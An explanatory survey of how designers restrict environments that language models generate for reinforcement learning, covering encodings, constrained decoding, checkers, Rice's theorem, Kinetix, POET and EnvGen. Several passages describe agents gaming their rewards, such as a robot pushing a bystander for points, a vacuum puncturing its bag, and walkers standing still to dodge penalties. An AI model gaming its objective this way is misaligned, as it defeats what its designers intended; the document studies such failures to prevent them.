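# Restricting what AI-generated environments can contain: domain-specific languages, typed grammars and approved interfaces

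## Generated environments and the ways to restrict them

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in a simulated world, its environment, and receives a reward, a number that is higher when the agent does well. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. People used to build nearly all environments by hand. Programs now build many of them, and increasingly the program is a language model that writes the environment as code. Code can express almost any environment, including ones that the designer of the training would have ruled out. Designers therefore have reason to restrict what the model can write, or to check the result before an agent learns from it.

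### The parts of an environment

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to cross a bridge with moving segments. This small example has every part that an environment needs. The actions and observations below are those of the simulated robot in the paper's experiments.

| Part | On the bridge |
| --- | --- |
| Starting states | The robot stands at the near end; each segment has an initial position |
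| Rules of change | Physics and the chosen action move the robot; the segments slide |
| Actions | Do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn clockwise, turn anticlockwise, jump |
| Observations | Joint positions and speeds, and a camera picture of 64 by 64 pixels |
| Reward | More for getting further across |
| Ending condition | The robot falls off |

A working version would presumably also end when the robot reaches the far side.

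The usual mathematical form of an environment is the partially observable Markov decision process. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a set of observations O, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a function from states to observations, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later reward count for less. "Partially observable" means that the agent gets the observation and never the full state, just as the robot's camera does not show the segment behind it.

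The reward matters as much as the objects in the environment. If the robot is rewarded for every second it spends on a moving segment, it will learn to balance on the same bridge instead of crossing it. Checking only the objects therefore doesn't show what the agent will learn to do with them.

The generator is the program or model that proposes new environments, the encoding is the format it writes them in, and the engine is the fixed program that runs them. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model as the generator, Python programs as the encoding and the game Craftax as the engine. The programs place blocks and creatures, but they can also change the combat formulas and the conditions for unlocking the next dungeon floor, so the rules can vary even though the engine is fixed. An older system, POET, used a much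 more restricted encoding. According to its co-developer Jeff Clune in *AI-GAs* (2019), the encoding was a short list of numbers for the hilliness of an obstacle course, the width of its gaps and the height of its tree stumps, and the generator copied an existing list and altered it slightly.

The encoding and the engine together determine the expressible set, which is all the environments that valid text in the encoding can describe. A more capable generator will find more of that set, but it cannot produce an environment outside it unless it can alter the encoding or the engine.

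### A teacher that picks the levels

Dennis and colleagues wanted to automate this work because building a good variety of training worlds takes developers a lot of time, and because nobody can list every real-world edge case in advance. They named the problem *unsupervised environment design*. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of obstacles in a maze, and a program chooses settings for them to suit the agent's current abilities. Each complete setting is a level. Researchers often describe the program as a teacher choosing levels for a student, the agent. The choice of open features already restricts what levels can contain, since a teacher that can set only obstacle positions cannot add a river.

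Random placement rarely produces anything as structured as a maze. A teacher that minimises the student's reward learns to wall off the goal, which makes the level impossible and useless. Dennis and colleagues instead had the teacher maximise regret, which is the gap between the student's result and the best possible result on that level. They estimated this gap using a second agent allied with the teacher. Both agents fail on an impossible level, so the gap is zero and the teacher gains nothing by building it.

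Calculating exact regret requires the best possible policy (rule for choosing actions) for each level, which nobody has in a complex world. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common substitutes on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator. One showed no correlation with how much the agent stood to learn. The other correlated only weakly, and was noisy enough to rank mastered levels alongside useful ones. They switched to a simpler score, *learnability*, which is p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves the level.

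If a full crossing of the bridge counts as success and everything else as failure, a level's score is p(1 − p), where p is the robot's chance of success. The score is 0 if the robot never crosses (p = 0) or always crosses (p = 1), and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. The factor p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room left for improvement. Their product is also the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. Rutherford and colleagues ran their agent on thousands of random levels, kept those with the highest scores and trained on a mixture of these and fresh random ones. This method beat the earlier methods in all four of their test domains.

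*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) explains the zeros at either end for language models that learn to answer maths questions. Several common algorithms adjust the model according to how far each attempt's reward lies from the average for that question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average and the question changes nothing in the model. If four succeed, the rewards differ from the average by +0.5 or −0.5, and the model can learn from the question. By favouring such questions, Foster and colleagues matched the best test accuracy of the ordinary methods in 1.5 to 3.3 times fewer training steps, on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Their theorem sets only an upper limit on the expected gain, which is small when learnability is low, so high learnability does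 not guarantee a large gain.

The score p(1 − p) can be high even when an agent has nothing left to learn. It goes back to *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), whose general version is p(p* − p), where p* is the success rate of the best possible policy. If a bridge segment collapses at random in 40% of attempts, p* is 0.6. A robot that already crosses 60% of the time cannot improve, because its remaining failures are due to chance. The general version gives 0, but p(1 − p) gives 0.24, close to its maximum. Estimates of p can also be misleading. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out that a predicted success rate of one half can come from a mixture of very easy and very hard questions that the predictor cannot tell apart, and such a mixture teaches almost nothing. Mitsides and colleagues found that their agent ignored the goal of a level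 and collected the game's easy early rewards, so a low p could mean either a hard level or an agent that was not pursuing the goal. They added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent expected return in the main game.

The score p(1 − p) measures only difficulty, which is a more basic limit for a designer who wants to exclude certain content. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, even if the designer would have banned it.

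### Why some researchers want the widest encoding

Some researchers would like the loop of new levels and new skills to run forever, a property called *open-endedness*. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) define it formally in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system is open-ended for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if, however much the observer has seen, something harder to predict is still to come. It is learnable if seeing more past output makes later output easier to predict, which is different from the p(1 − p) measure also called learnability. A television showing pure noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the distribution of the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new distributions, its output is not learnable, because the old channels carry no information about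 the next.

Existing systems eventually stop passing this test. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learned from 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to limits on the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. They expect POET to stall once its agents can handle every terrain that its parameters can describe.

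Clune had drawn the same lesson about POET five years earlier. Its list of numbers could never produce a door, a tyre swing, a swimming world or a game of chess. He asked for an encoding that could express any possible learning environment, and called such an encoding *Darwin complete*. The name is an analogy with *Turing complete* programming languages, which can express any computation that a computer can carry out, given enough time and memory.

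Clune wants one because he thinks researchers may reach general artificial intelligence sooner by building an algorithm that produces it than by assembling it piece by piece. He calls such algorithms AI-generating algorithms, and they would need to learn the network's architecture, the learning rule and the training environments. He cites evolution on Earth as proof that this kind of approach can work. He also argues that the steps towards an ambitious goal are unpredictable. The microwave oven, for example, came out of radar research, and rewarding engineers for faster ways of heating food would not have produced it. His point is about goals, but it also applies to encodings, because a designer who restricts what an encoding can express may exclude a step that would have turned out to matter.

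Hughes and colleagues expect that scaling up models trained on fixed collections of human text and images will soon bring diminishing returns. They also expect that a system able to outdo people across a wide range of tasks will have to make its own discoveries through experiment. This approach has attracted funding. In May 2026 The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reported that the company, co-led by Hughes's co-author Tim Rocktäschel, was betting on open-ended algorithms as the fastest route to superintelligence. The company had not yet published any concrete technical results.

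It is unclear how much this case depends on a wide encoding. Hughes and colleagues themselves count AlphaGo as open-ended for human observers, even though it lacked generality and never left the fixed rules of Go. In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object that novel and learnable products need not make an agent any better at anything. They define an environment as open-ended if an agent can keep improving its reward by taking in useful information at a steady rate. In their example, the agent chooses any finite selection from an endless list of items, each with a hidden value that is usually negative, and receives the noisy total. There is always another good item to find. This is a toy problem, but it suggests that endless learning can come from a small fixed rule. A wide encoding has the separate benefit of adding variety.

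Advocates of broad encodings also acknowledge a drawback. Faldor and colleagues note that the search for useful environments may become intractable when the encoding can express everything. Their own system writes Python, which is Turing complete, but they confined it to a single physics simulator as a first step. Clune, who had proposed neural networks as a Darwin-complete encoding, conceded that these might prove "too expressive" and that researchers might want to keep every environment inside a physics simulator. Researchers have still continued to work on neural environments. *SIMA 2* (2025) cites Clune's idea of a network that serves as a universal world model and reports what it calls an initial step, in which an agent trained in urban scenes generated by the world model Genie 3 and was tested in natural ones.

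On safety, Hughes and colleagues warn that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design and often have no clear objective that a person could adjust. This difficulty is similar to the tension between control and creativity that Adrien Ecoffet, Clune and Joel Lehman wrote about in 2020.

### Where a restriction can act

The permitted set is the set of environments that a designer is willing to have generated. A restriction is meant to keep every environment that reaches the agent within that set. Suppose the designer of the bridge wants to rule out environments in which the robot earns reward by pushing another robot off. The designer can enforce this at four points: in the encoding, while the environment is being written, in the finished text and while the environment is running.

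Designers can restrict an environment at the encoding by making unwanted content impossible to write down. An editor with a fixed set of parts might offer only the number, width and speed of the segments, which leaves no way to describe a second robot. A task grammar gives rules for combining approved goals and conditions into tasks. A domain-specific language goes further and describes whole worlds in a small syntax with its own engine. Designers who need more freedom can keep a general-purpose language such as Python and let the code call only functions on an approved list.

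A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so restrictions can be applied as it writes. Constrained decoding does this by blocking, at each step, the tokens that would break a formal rule. It enforces only the rule it is given, so if the grammar allows "push" and "reward" in the same expression, the decoder will too.

A validity checker can read the finished text before anything runs. Faldor and colleagues have a language model compare each new task and its code with similar earlier ones, although the model judges whether the task is interesting, not whether it should be allowed. This kind of checking has a hard limit when the language is Turing-complete, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Most general questions about a program's behaviour are no easier. A neural world model is even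 harder to check by reading, because the rules for how its world changes are spread through the network's weights.

Some faults appear only when the environment runs. For example, a sliding segment may sweep the other robot into the water and benefit the first robot, even though no line of the code mentions pushing. Mitsides and colleagues have the agent play each new level briefly, and they discard programs that fail to compile or crash. A test for banned content could work in the same way, but it would cover only what the agent did in the trial. A more skilful agent later in training might discover a way to push the other robot that did not come up in the trial.

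## Deciding what a generated environment must not contain

A checker can't test for a worry such as "the robot might learn to hurt others" until the designer turns it into a yes-or-no question about something the checker can observe. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, show how to do this for untrusted programs. They treat a running program as a sequence of observable events. The designer names a set of prohibited events, and a program satisfies the policy if none of its possible runs contains one. In their example, the program must not write to cells 0 to 511 of its storage, which represent the boot sector of a disk.

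On the bridge, the designer might prohibit the event "robot A touches robot B, and B leaves the bridge within one second". This wording allows a push that damages B without moving it off the bridge, which the designer may not have intended. Enforcing it also requires an engine that records contacts. Hamlen and colleagues point out that a checker can fail because it cannot observe the relevant events, or because it lacks the computing power to predict them. A checker that never receives the contact data has the first problem, which a better algorithm won't fix.

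Sometimes the designer cannot name the events to exclude. In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that failures of open-ended systems are hard to list in advance because the output keeps going beyond what the designer specified. They instead define an output as safe if its expected harm, given what the observer knows so far, is no more than a threshold ε. This definition doesn't require a list of failures, but someone has to estimate the harm. They still see a use for fixed rules, which can prevent certain classes of failure even though no set of rules covers every unsafe behaviour.

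### Four kinds of exclusion

A checker can establish different things depending on what the designer wants to exclude. "Free code" in the table means code in a general-purpose language such as Python.

| Exclusion | Example | Reading the text | Running the environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part | A second robot | Enough if the encoding has a fixed list of parts; not in general for free code | A monitor can catch the object when the engine creates it |
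| Structure | No way to reach the far side | Enough in a small finite world, by search; not in general for free code | One crossing proves that the goal is reachable; failures prove nothing |
| Dynamics or incentive | Harming a bystander pays | Enough for an explicit reward term in a simple encoding; not in general for side effects of the rules | Training may expose the incentive but cannot rule it out |
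| Host effect | The program opens a network connection | Enough if the encoding has no such instruction; not in general for free code | A monitor can block the attempt |

If an environment can only use parts from a fixed list, a search by name can find a second robot because the environment has to mention it. The search is unreliable for a Python program, which can assemble the name from fragments or create the robot only after a long calculation. It can also miss a second robot built from boxes, hinges and motors, because the generator doesn't have to use the word "robot".

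For structure, *Carrying is Hard* (2026), a study of two puzzle games, precisely defines a game as a set of levels, a function that lists the configurations reachable in one step, and a test for whether a configuration is solved. A level is solvable if some sequence of steps leads to a configuration that passes the test. Checking this requires a search, which can be enormous. With the robot's six actions, there are about 3.7 million billion possible sequences of 20 decisions. A small maze is much easier to check because most sequences lead back to squares the search has already visited.

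Running a level can prove that it is solvable, but not that a prohibited event can never happen in it. *You Can't Solve These Super Mario Bros. Levels* (Demaine, Hall and colleagues, 2024) explains that a program that tries every sequence of inputs will eventually solve any solvable level, but may search forever on an unsolvable one. A designer can therefore require a demonstrated solution before admitting a level, and will lose only the solvable levels that are too hard for the current solver. If the rule is instead that pushing must never happen, a single push proves that the environment breaks it, but even a thousand runs without a push don't prove that the environment complies.

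Deciding which incentives to exclude is harder still. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and might discover that it can puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever. Nothing in the reward refers to the bag. Similarly, suppose the bridge robot earns 100 points for crossing and loses one point per second, and a bystander blocks a narrow segment. If the robot waits for the bystander to move, it crosses in 40 seconds and earns 60 points, but if it pushes the bystander off, it crosses in 30 seconds and earns 70.

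In a small finite world, the designer can detect this by solving the level twice, once with every action available and once without the actions that harm the bystander. If the first solution scores higher, harming the bystander raises the maximum score. In a large world, the designer has only the policies that training found. A policy that scores 70 points by pushing the bystander does not strictly prove the same thing, because an undiscovered policy that jumps harmlessly might score 75. This matters little in practice, because an agent that has found the push and not the jump will probably learn to push.

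Effects on the host computer are easier to control, even though reading unrestricted code cannot settle whether they will occur. Hamlen and colleagues show that guaranteeing the absence of a prohibited event is equivalent to the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. A monitor that runs alongside the program needs to look only one step ahead to intervene before, for example, the program writes to the boot sector. The intervention may come hours into a run, and someone may then have to undo a half-finished computation.

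### Rice's theorem and the worlds that escape it

A theorem that Henry Rice proved in the early 1950s limits what a procedure can determine by reading unrestricted code. If a question is about what a program computes, and the answer isn't the same for all programs, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program in a general-purpose language. The theorem doesn't apply to questions about how a program is written, such as whether it contains an if-statement.

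A similar argument shows that no checker can perfectly decide whether a program will do something such as access the network. For any program p, we can write a new program that runs p inside a simulated computer with no network and then opens a real connection. The new program opens the connection only if p finishes, so a perfect checker could be used to determine whether p ever stops, which Turing proved no program can do for every p. The course slides *23 program analysis* use the same construction with division by zero as the forbidden act.

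The theorem rules out a checker that answers correctly for every program, but useful checkers are still possible. The software engineer Bertrand Meyer notes in Communications of the ACM that existing tools correctly establish whether programs stop for very large classes of programs. A checker can also enforce a stricter property than the one the designer cares about. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps. The checker can test this by simulating 100 steps on every possible input of length 100, but it will reject a harmless program that needs 101 steps.

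Another option is to use an encoding whose worlds have only finitely many states. A checker can begin at the starting state, try every action, record each new state and repeat from there. This search must eventually end, and by then it has covered every reachable state. Such an encoding can still allow a lot of freedom. In the puzzle game *Baba is You*, players rewrite the rules by pushing words around the level, yet *Baba is You is Undecidable* (Geller, 2022) explains that an algorithm can determine whether any level of the unmodified game is winnable. The game has finitely many kinds of object and cuts any stack of more than six identical objects back to six, so a finite level has finitely many reachable states. Geller then added an infinitely long corridor, two tiles high, to one side of the level and proved that no algorithm can determine whether every level of this modified game is winnable.

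Some properties of a program's output can't be decided even when every program is guaranteed to stop. Primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute using only loops whose length is fixed before they start, always finish. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes that Rice's theorem is false for them. But Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, shows that their decidable properties still form a limited class. Suppose a level-building program takes a seed number and always finishes. A checker can find out whether seed 5 produces a second robot by running the program. But if the seeds have no upper limit, no procedure can determine, for every such program, whether any seed produces a second robot. The program could add that robot only when some other computation stops within the number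 of steps given by the seed, so answering the question would mean determining whether that computation ever stops.

Even a finite world may be too large to search, so the useful distinction for a designer is between worlds that are small enough to search and worlds that are not. A grid of 10 by 10 squares with three possible contents per square has about 5 × 10^47 arrangements. Every real computer is finite too, but a gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible settings. *Recursed is not Recursive* (2020) studies a game in which jumping into a chest creates a new room, and shows that capping the number of steps makes it decidable whether a level can be solved. If the cap grows only polynomially with the size of the level, the problem is still NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every level.

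### Soundness and completeness

A restriction is sound if every environment it admits is permitted (A ⊆ P), and complete if it admits every permitted environment (P ⊆ A), where A is the set of environments it admits and P is the permitted set. Suppose the designer tries to ban environments that reward harming a bystander by rejecting every environment with a second robot. The table uses Meyer's names for the four outcomes.

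| | The check admits it | The check rejects it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The designer would permit it** | Accepted desirable: one robot crosses an empty bridge | False alarm: two robots carry a plank across together |
| **The designer would ban it** | Missed violation: one robot saves time by shoving a dog off the bridge | Caught violation: two robots race, and one earns a bonus if the other falls |

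This check is unsound, because it can miss violations, and incomplete, because it can raise false alarms. A checker that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete, but Rice's theorem shows that no checker can be both for a behavioural property of free code.

Whether a checker's mistake counts as a false alarm or a missed violation depends on what the designer wants. Meyer gives the example of a tool that mistakes live code for dead code, which can never run. If the tool only warns programmers about bad style, the mistake is a false alarm. If it deletes dead code automatically, the same mistake is a missed violation and breaks the program. Likewise, a checker that wrongly calls a bridge uncrossable is too strict for a designer who wants crossable bridges, but too lax for one who wants uncrossable bridges to test whether the agent gives up.

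Meyer considers missed violations worse than false alarms in principle, but warns that programmers abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. An environment designer can tolerate more of them because the generator can produce another level whenever one is rejected. False alarms still waste computing time, and they reduce variety if the check keeps rejecting the same sort of level. For example, a check that rejects any level with a second robot removes all cooperative tasks.

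Suppose a generator proposes 1,000 levels, of which the designer would ban 50. The check rejects 90 levels, including 45 of those 50, so half the rejections are false alarms. Of the 910 levels admitted, 905 (99.5%) are fine. But a teacher that selects levels for learnability doesn't sample evenly from the 910. If the agent solves the five bad levels about half the time, they will score near the maximum and could take up far more than 0.5% of its training.

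### Searching without trying the worst cases

Ecoffet and his co-authors discuss this kind of loss of control in open-ended search generally. They distinguish between the experimenter's ideal objective (which includes not causing harm), the incentives programmed into the search, and the incentives the resulting agents acquire. Their main example is evolution, which selected for survival and reproduction. It gave people desires that used to serve those ends, but people now use birth control.

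The designer therefore influences the results indirectly. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or designs a multiplayer online game, setting the conditions and incentives without specifying the products. They suggest measuring how predictable the results are by running a search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random seeds. If the copies diverge widely, one run without unwanted content is weak evidence that the next will also be free of it. The paper has no experiments of its own and makes few confident recommendations.

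One of its proposals concerns *selective discovery*, the problem of finding desirable points in a search space without ever evaluating catastrophic ones. Ecoffet and colleagues propose two benchmarks. In the simpler one, a search must discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that makes the robot crash into a wall. The other uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution found so far in each of many categories. The experimenter lists wanted and unwanted categories, and the search must find excellent solutions in the wanted ones without ever finding a high-scoring solution in an unwanted one.

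Requiring that a prohibited environment never run is stricter than filtering, because some filters have to run an environment to check it. How much this matters depends on what is being excluded. Running a simulated push once with learning switched off harms nobody, but a program that deletes files on an unprotected host does harm the first time it runs.

The search must avoid a region it has never visited, so it needs some prior information about where that region lies. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using the semantic relationships between categories. Sheth and colleagues suggest, among other methods, keeping the search within a small distance of behaviours already known to be safe. That would keep the search safe only if small changes have small effects, which may not be true on the bridge, where widening a gap by a centimetre can turn waiting for the bystander into a losing strategy.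 It would also exclude anything valuable far from the known examples, which is what an open-ended search is supposed to find.

### Whether the harm lies in the content

Most of the exclusions above treat harm as something an environment contains. This works well for effects on the host computer, since a program that deletes the designer's files does damage whatever the agent learns from it. It works less well for the parts of an environment, because parts that are harmless separately can have unwanted effects in combination. Demaine and colleagues showed that ordinary enemies in several Super Mario games can serve as a computer's memory, with the number of enemies in one place representing a stored number. The construction fits in a level of fixed size, although it needs unlimited enemies and either a very long timer or none. Inspecting the parts one at a time would not reveal the computer.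 Sheth and colleagues make the same point about systems of several agents, which can settle into harmful behaviour even when each agent's incentives look benign. Similarly, a narrow bridge, a bystander and a reward for speed are each acceptable, but together they reward the robot for pushing the bystander.

An environment that encourages unsafe behavior can also be useful. Sheth and colleagues propose red-teaming open-ended systems (deliberately attacking them to find their weaknesses), partly with environments built to encourage unsafe output. This is a proposal, not an experimental result, but the same reasoning applies to the bridge. A level that rewards pushing is a good test of whether a trained robot will push. Nearly the same level, with a large enough penalty for contact, could teach the robot to wait.

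A designer who removes every bystander and fragile object from training may produce an agent that is careless with both. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a vacuum cleaner that breaks a vase because it never encountered one in training and doesn't understand that vases are fragile. When the concern is incentives, it therefore makes more sense to restrict how an environment is used than what appears in it. If a level rewards pushing, the designer of the bridge could use it only for tests in which the agent does not learn. Training levels could include a bystander only when the reward makes waiting the better choice.

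## Editors with a fixed set of parts

The simplest way to restrict an encoding is to let the generator place and adjust parts but not write code. The engine handles everything else, and the generator cannot change it. Such an editor can still express a wide range of environments. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) has an editor with only four kinds of part, and it can express a walking robot, a game of pinball and a lunar lander.

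### The parts of a Kinetix scene

A Kinetix scene is a two-dimensional world of circles, convex polygons (shapes without dents), joints and thrusters. Each circle or polygon has settings such as position, speed, density, friction and bounciness, and some shapes are fixed in place. A joint connects two shapes and either holds them rigid or lets them turn. A turning joint can have a motor and a limited range of motion. A thruster pushes the shape it sits on. The agent acts only through the motors and thrusters. In the main experiments, it could run each motor forwards, backwards or not at all, and switch each thruster on or off.

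The engine, Jax2D, runs the same routine at each time step. It applies gravity, finds which shapes overlap, and adds the effects of the motors and thrusters. It then pushes overlapping shapes apart and pulls jointed shapes back together, repeating this several times because correcting one pair can disturb another. Finally, it moves everything. The generator supplies the numbers for this routine but can't change the routine itself.

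The reward never changes either. Each scene has a green shape and a blue shape. The agent gains 1 point if they touch and loses 1 point if the green shape touches a red one, and either event ends the attempt. An untrained agent may rarely make the green and blue shapes touch by chance, so Matthews and colleagues add a small reward at each step, κ(d_t − d_{t+1}), where d_t is the distance between the two shapes at step t and κ is a constant. If we ignore the discount on later reward, these small rewards add up to κ times the total reduction in distance. With κ = 0.2, the agent earns 0.4 from them if the green shape starts 3 units from the blue one and ends 1 unit away, whatever route it took.

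Scenes come in three sizes, each with a maximum number of parts.

| Scene size | Circles | Polygons | Thrusters | Joints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Large | 4 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Every level includes four large fixed polygons as its floor, ceiling and side walls. If these count towards the maximum, as they seem to, a small scene has room for only one more polygon and two circles.

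### Random levels and the filters on them

The random generator starts with an empty scene and adds shapes one at a time, either loose or joined to an existing shape. It tries to avoid adding shapes that overlap others. Every level has exactly one green shape, exactly one blue shape and at least one motor or thruster.

Some of these levels solve themselves, for example because a green ball rolls down a slope into the blue shape. The generator therefore runs each level with every motor and thruster off, and discards it if the green shape still reaches the blue one. A longer run catches more of these levels. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026), which reuses the Kinetix generator, rejects levels that solve themselves within 64 steps, but an attempt can last 256, so a level where the ball takes 100 steps to reach the blue shape would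 pass the filter.

Unsolvable levels are harder to catch. Matthews and colleagues consider it largely intractable to identify them, so the generator doesn't check for them. They rely instead on the curriculum method of Rutherford and colleagues, which favours levels with high learnability and here selects the 1,024 highest-scoring levels out of 12,288 at a time. An unsolvable level scores zero, but so does a solvable one that the agent has never solved, so a designer can't use the score to tell which levels are solvable. Some unsolvable levels presumably still reach the agent, because half of the levels it trains on are new random ones.

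The curriculum mattered more than the do-nothing filter. Removing the filter made no large difference on medium levels, probably because a trained agent nearly always succeeds on levels that need no action, so these levels score close to zero. Training on random levels without the curriculum gave significantly worse results.

The operations that build a level can also edit an existing one by adding, changing or removing a shape. This suits algorithms that evolve levels through small mutations, because every edit produces a valid Kinetix scene, whereas an edited program might not compile. Valid edits don't guarantee a good search, though. Matthews and colleagues tried ACCEL, which edits levels that have already proved useful, and found no significant improvement over random levels.

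### Training on random scenes

For each size, Matthews and colleagues trained agents on random levels for 5 billion interactions, using five random seeds. They tested the agents on the hand-made levels of that size, out of 74 across all sizes, without letting them practice on those levels. The agents quickly learned to solve most of the small levels and solved a smaller share of the medium ones. On large levels, progress was slow and uneven. Matthews and colleagues suggest that random large levels are more often unsolvable, which leaves the agent less to learn from. Without the curriculum, agents trained on large levels did worse than a policy that acts at random.

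The editor can express all 74 test levels, and the random generator could in principle have produced any of them. The agent also sees the whole scene, so in theory a single policy could play every level perfectly. The experiment therefore tests whether practice on randomly arranged levels carries over to deliberately designed ones with the same parts and reward. It provides no evidence about how the agent would handle a new kind of part or a different goal.

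General training sometimes led to success on a level where training on that level alone failed. In a level called Car-Ramp, a car has to back away from the goal to get a run-up for a jump, which loses it some of the distance reward. Agents trained only on this level for a billion steps never reached the goal. The general agent, which had never seen the level, succeeded about 5% of the time, and a little further training made it reliable. This result comes from one trained general agent, and Matthews and colleagues stress that they saw the effect on only two of the 74 levels.

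Other researchers have since used Kinetix as a test bed. Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepPHY*, gave the hand-made levels to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They labelled each motor and thruster in the image, and the model replied with a list of whole numbers, such as 0 for off, 1 for forward and 2 for reverse. Across Kinetix and five other physics environments, even the strongest of the 17 models, all from mid-2025 or earlier, struggled to turn their knowledge of physics into precise control. *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025) uses 12 Kinetix tasks to study robot controllers that commit to several actions at a time.

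The 2026 work on task diversity uses a generator that can produce as many levels as a researcher asks for. It trains one agent on ten sets of small levels in turn, and varies the size of each set from a single level to 65,536. The paper concludes that diversity helps skills transfer but hinders an agent that has to keep learning new sets of tasks.

### From obstacle settings to drawn landscapes

Earlier parameter spaces were much narrower. The obstacle course for a two-legged walker in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) had five settings.

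| Setting | First value | Change per mutation | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stump height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Gap width | 0 to 0.8 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Step height | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Roughness | Random, up to 0.6 | Random, up to 0.6 | 10 |

Where the table gives a range, the engine picks each obstacle's size at random from that range. POET mutated a course only if its agent could already handle it. It kept a new course only if the agent scored between 50 and 300 on it, which excluded courses that were far too easy or far too hard. A score of 230 counted as solving a course. The space is bounded; for example, the upper end of the gap-width range can rise only 23 times before it reaches its maximum.

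The reward was also the same on every course. Agents gained points for moving forward, lost a few for tilting and effort, and lost 100 for falling. Knowing the reward in advance was not enough to predict how agents would behave. When Wang and colleagues trained agents from scratch on some of POET's hard courses, the agents learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stand still, because stopping avoided the penalty for falling.

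A year later, *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the settings with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. The first networks are so simple that the ground is often flat or evenly sloped. The landscape becomes more intricate as mutations adjust the connections or add new connections and units, which apply functions such as a sine or a square. In theory, such networks can produce any landscape at any level of detail.

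"Any landscape" here means any line with a single height at each position. The encoding excludes anything that moves, as well as overhangs, tunnels and bridges with a path beneath them, which need two heights at the same position.

Wang and colleagues counted the new courses that each system created and eventually solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, while Enhanced POET's was still rising at 60,000. They attribute the plateau to the old encoding running out of new courses. This is plausible, but Enhanced POET also had a better algorithm, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding. They accept that the new system will eventually run out of new obstacle courses too.

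The richer encoding is harder to inspect. A designer who wants no gap wider than 3 units can read the gap width from the settings of an original POET course. The network has no entry for gap width, so someone has to draw the ground and measure it. Wang and colleagues also could no longer judge how different two courses were by comparing their settings. Instead, they compared how the agents ranked on each course, counting two courses as different if different agents did well on them. On the old encoding, this measure led to the same diversity of courses as the hand-made one, but took 82% more computation.

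### Settings chosen by a language model

*EnvGen* (Zala, Cho and colleagues, 2024) had a language model choose the settings. Its main test was Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements that range from collecting wood to mining a diamond. GPT-4 filled in a blank form in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. One field set the terrain, with four options. Four more set the rarity of coal, iron, diamonds and trees, with three options each. The rest set the agent's starting supplies, with up to nine each of six materials and at most one each of six tools. The form allows about 20.7 billion combinations (4 × 3⁴ × 10⁶ × 2⁶), but all are still Crafter with different terrain and supplies.

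The model filled in four forms at a time. The agent trained in the resulting worlds and then in the ordinary game, and the model received the agent's success rate for each achievement before filling in the next four. After four rounds and another million steps in the ordinary game, the agent scored 32.2%, compared with 26.4% for the same kind of agent trained for the same total number of steps in the ordinary game alone. When Zala and colleagues replaced the field names with labels such as "parameter1", the score fell to 28.5%, removing nearly two thirds of the gain. This gives designers a practical reason to choose meaningful names for parts, since a language model can then use what it already knows about iron and pickaxes.

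Restricting the output was easy. Zala and colleagues examined all 109 configurations from their experiments and found that the simulators could handle every one. Their code also forces every setting into its allowed range, so the limits would hold even if the model's output didn't follow the instructions. A configuration can't change what a sword does or what counts as an achievement, but the programs that Mitsides and colleagues generated for Craftax, a successor to Crafter, can rewrite the combat formulas.

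### What fixed parts gain and cost

The main practical gain in Kinetix is speed. The same instructions simulate a running robot, a pinball table and a gripper, with only the numbers changed, so one graphics processor can simulate thousands of different scenes at once. In the paper's tests, Jax2D was about 4.5 times as fast as Box2D, the established engine it is based on, and more than 30 times as fast when run as part of a full training set-up. Even so, 5 billion interactions take roughly 35 hours for small scenes and 70 for large ones on a single processor.

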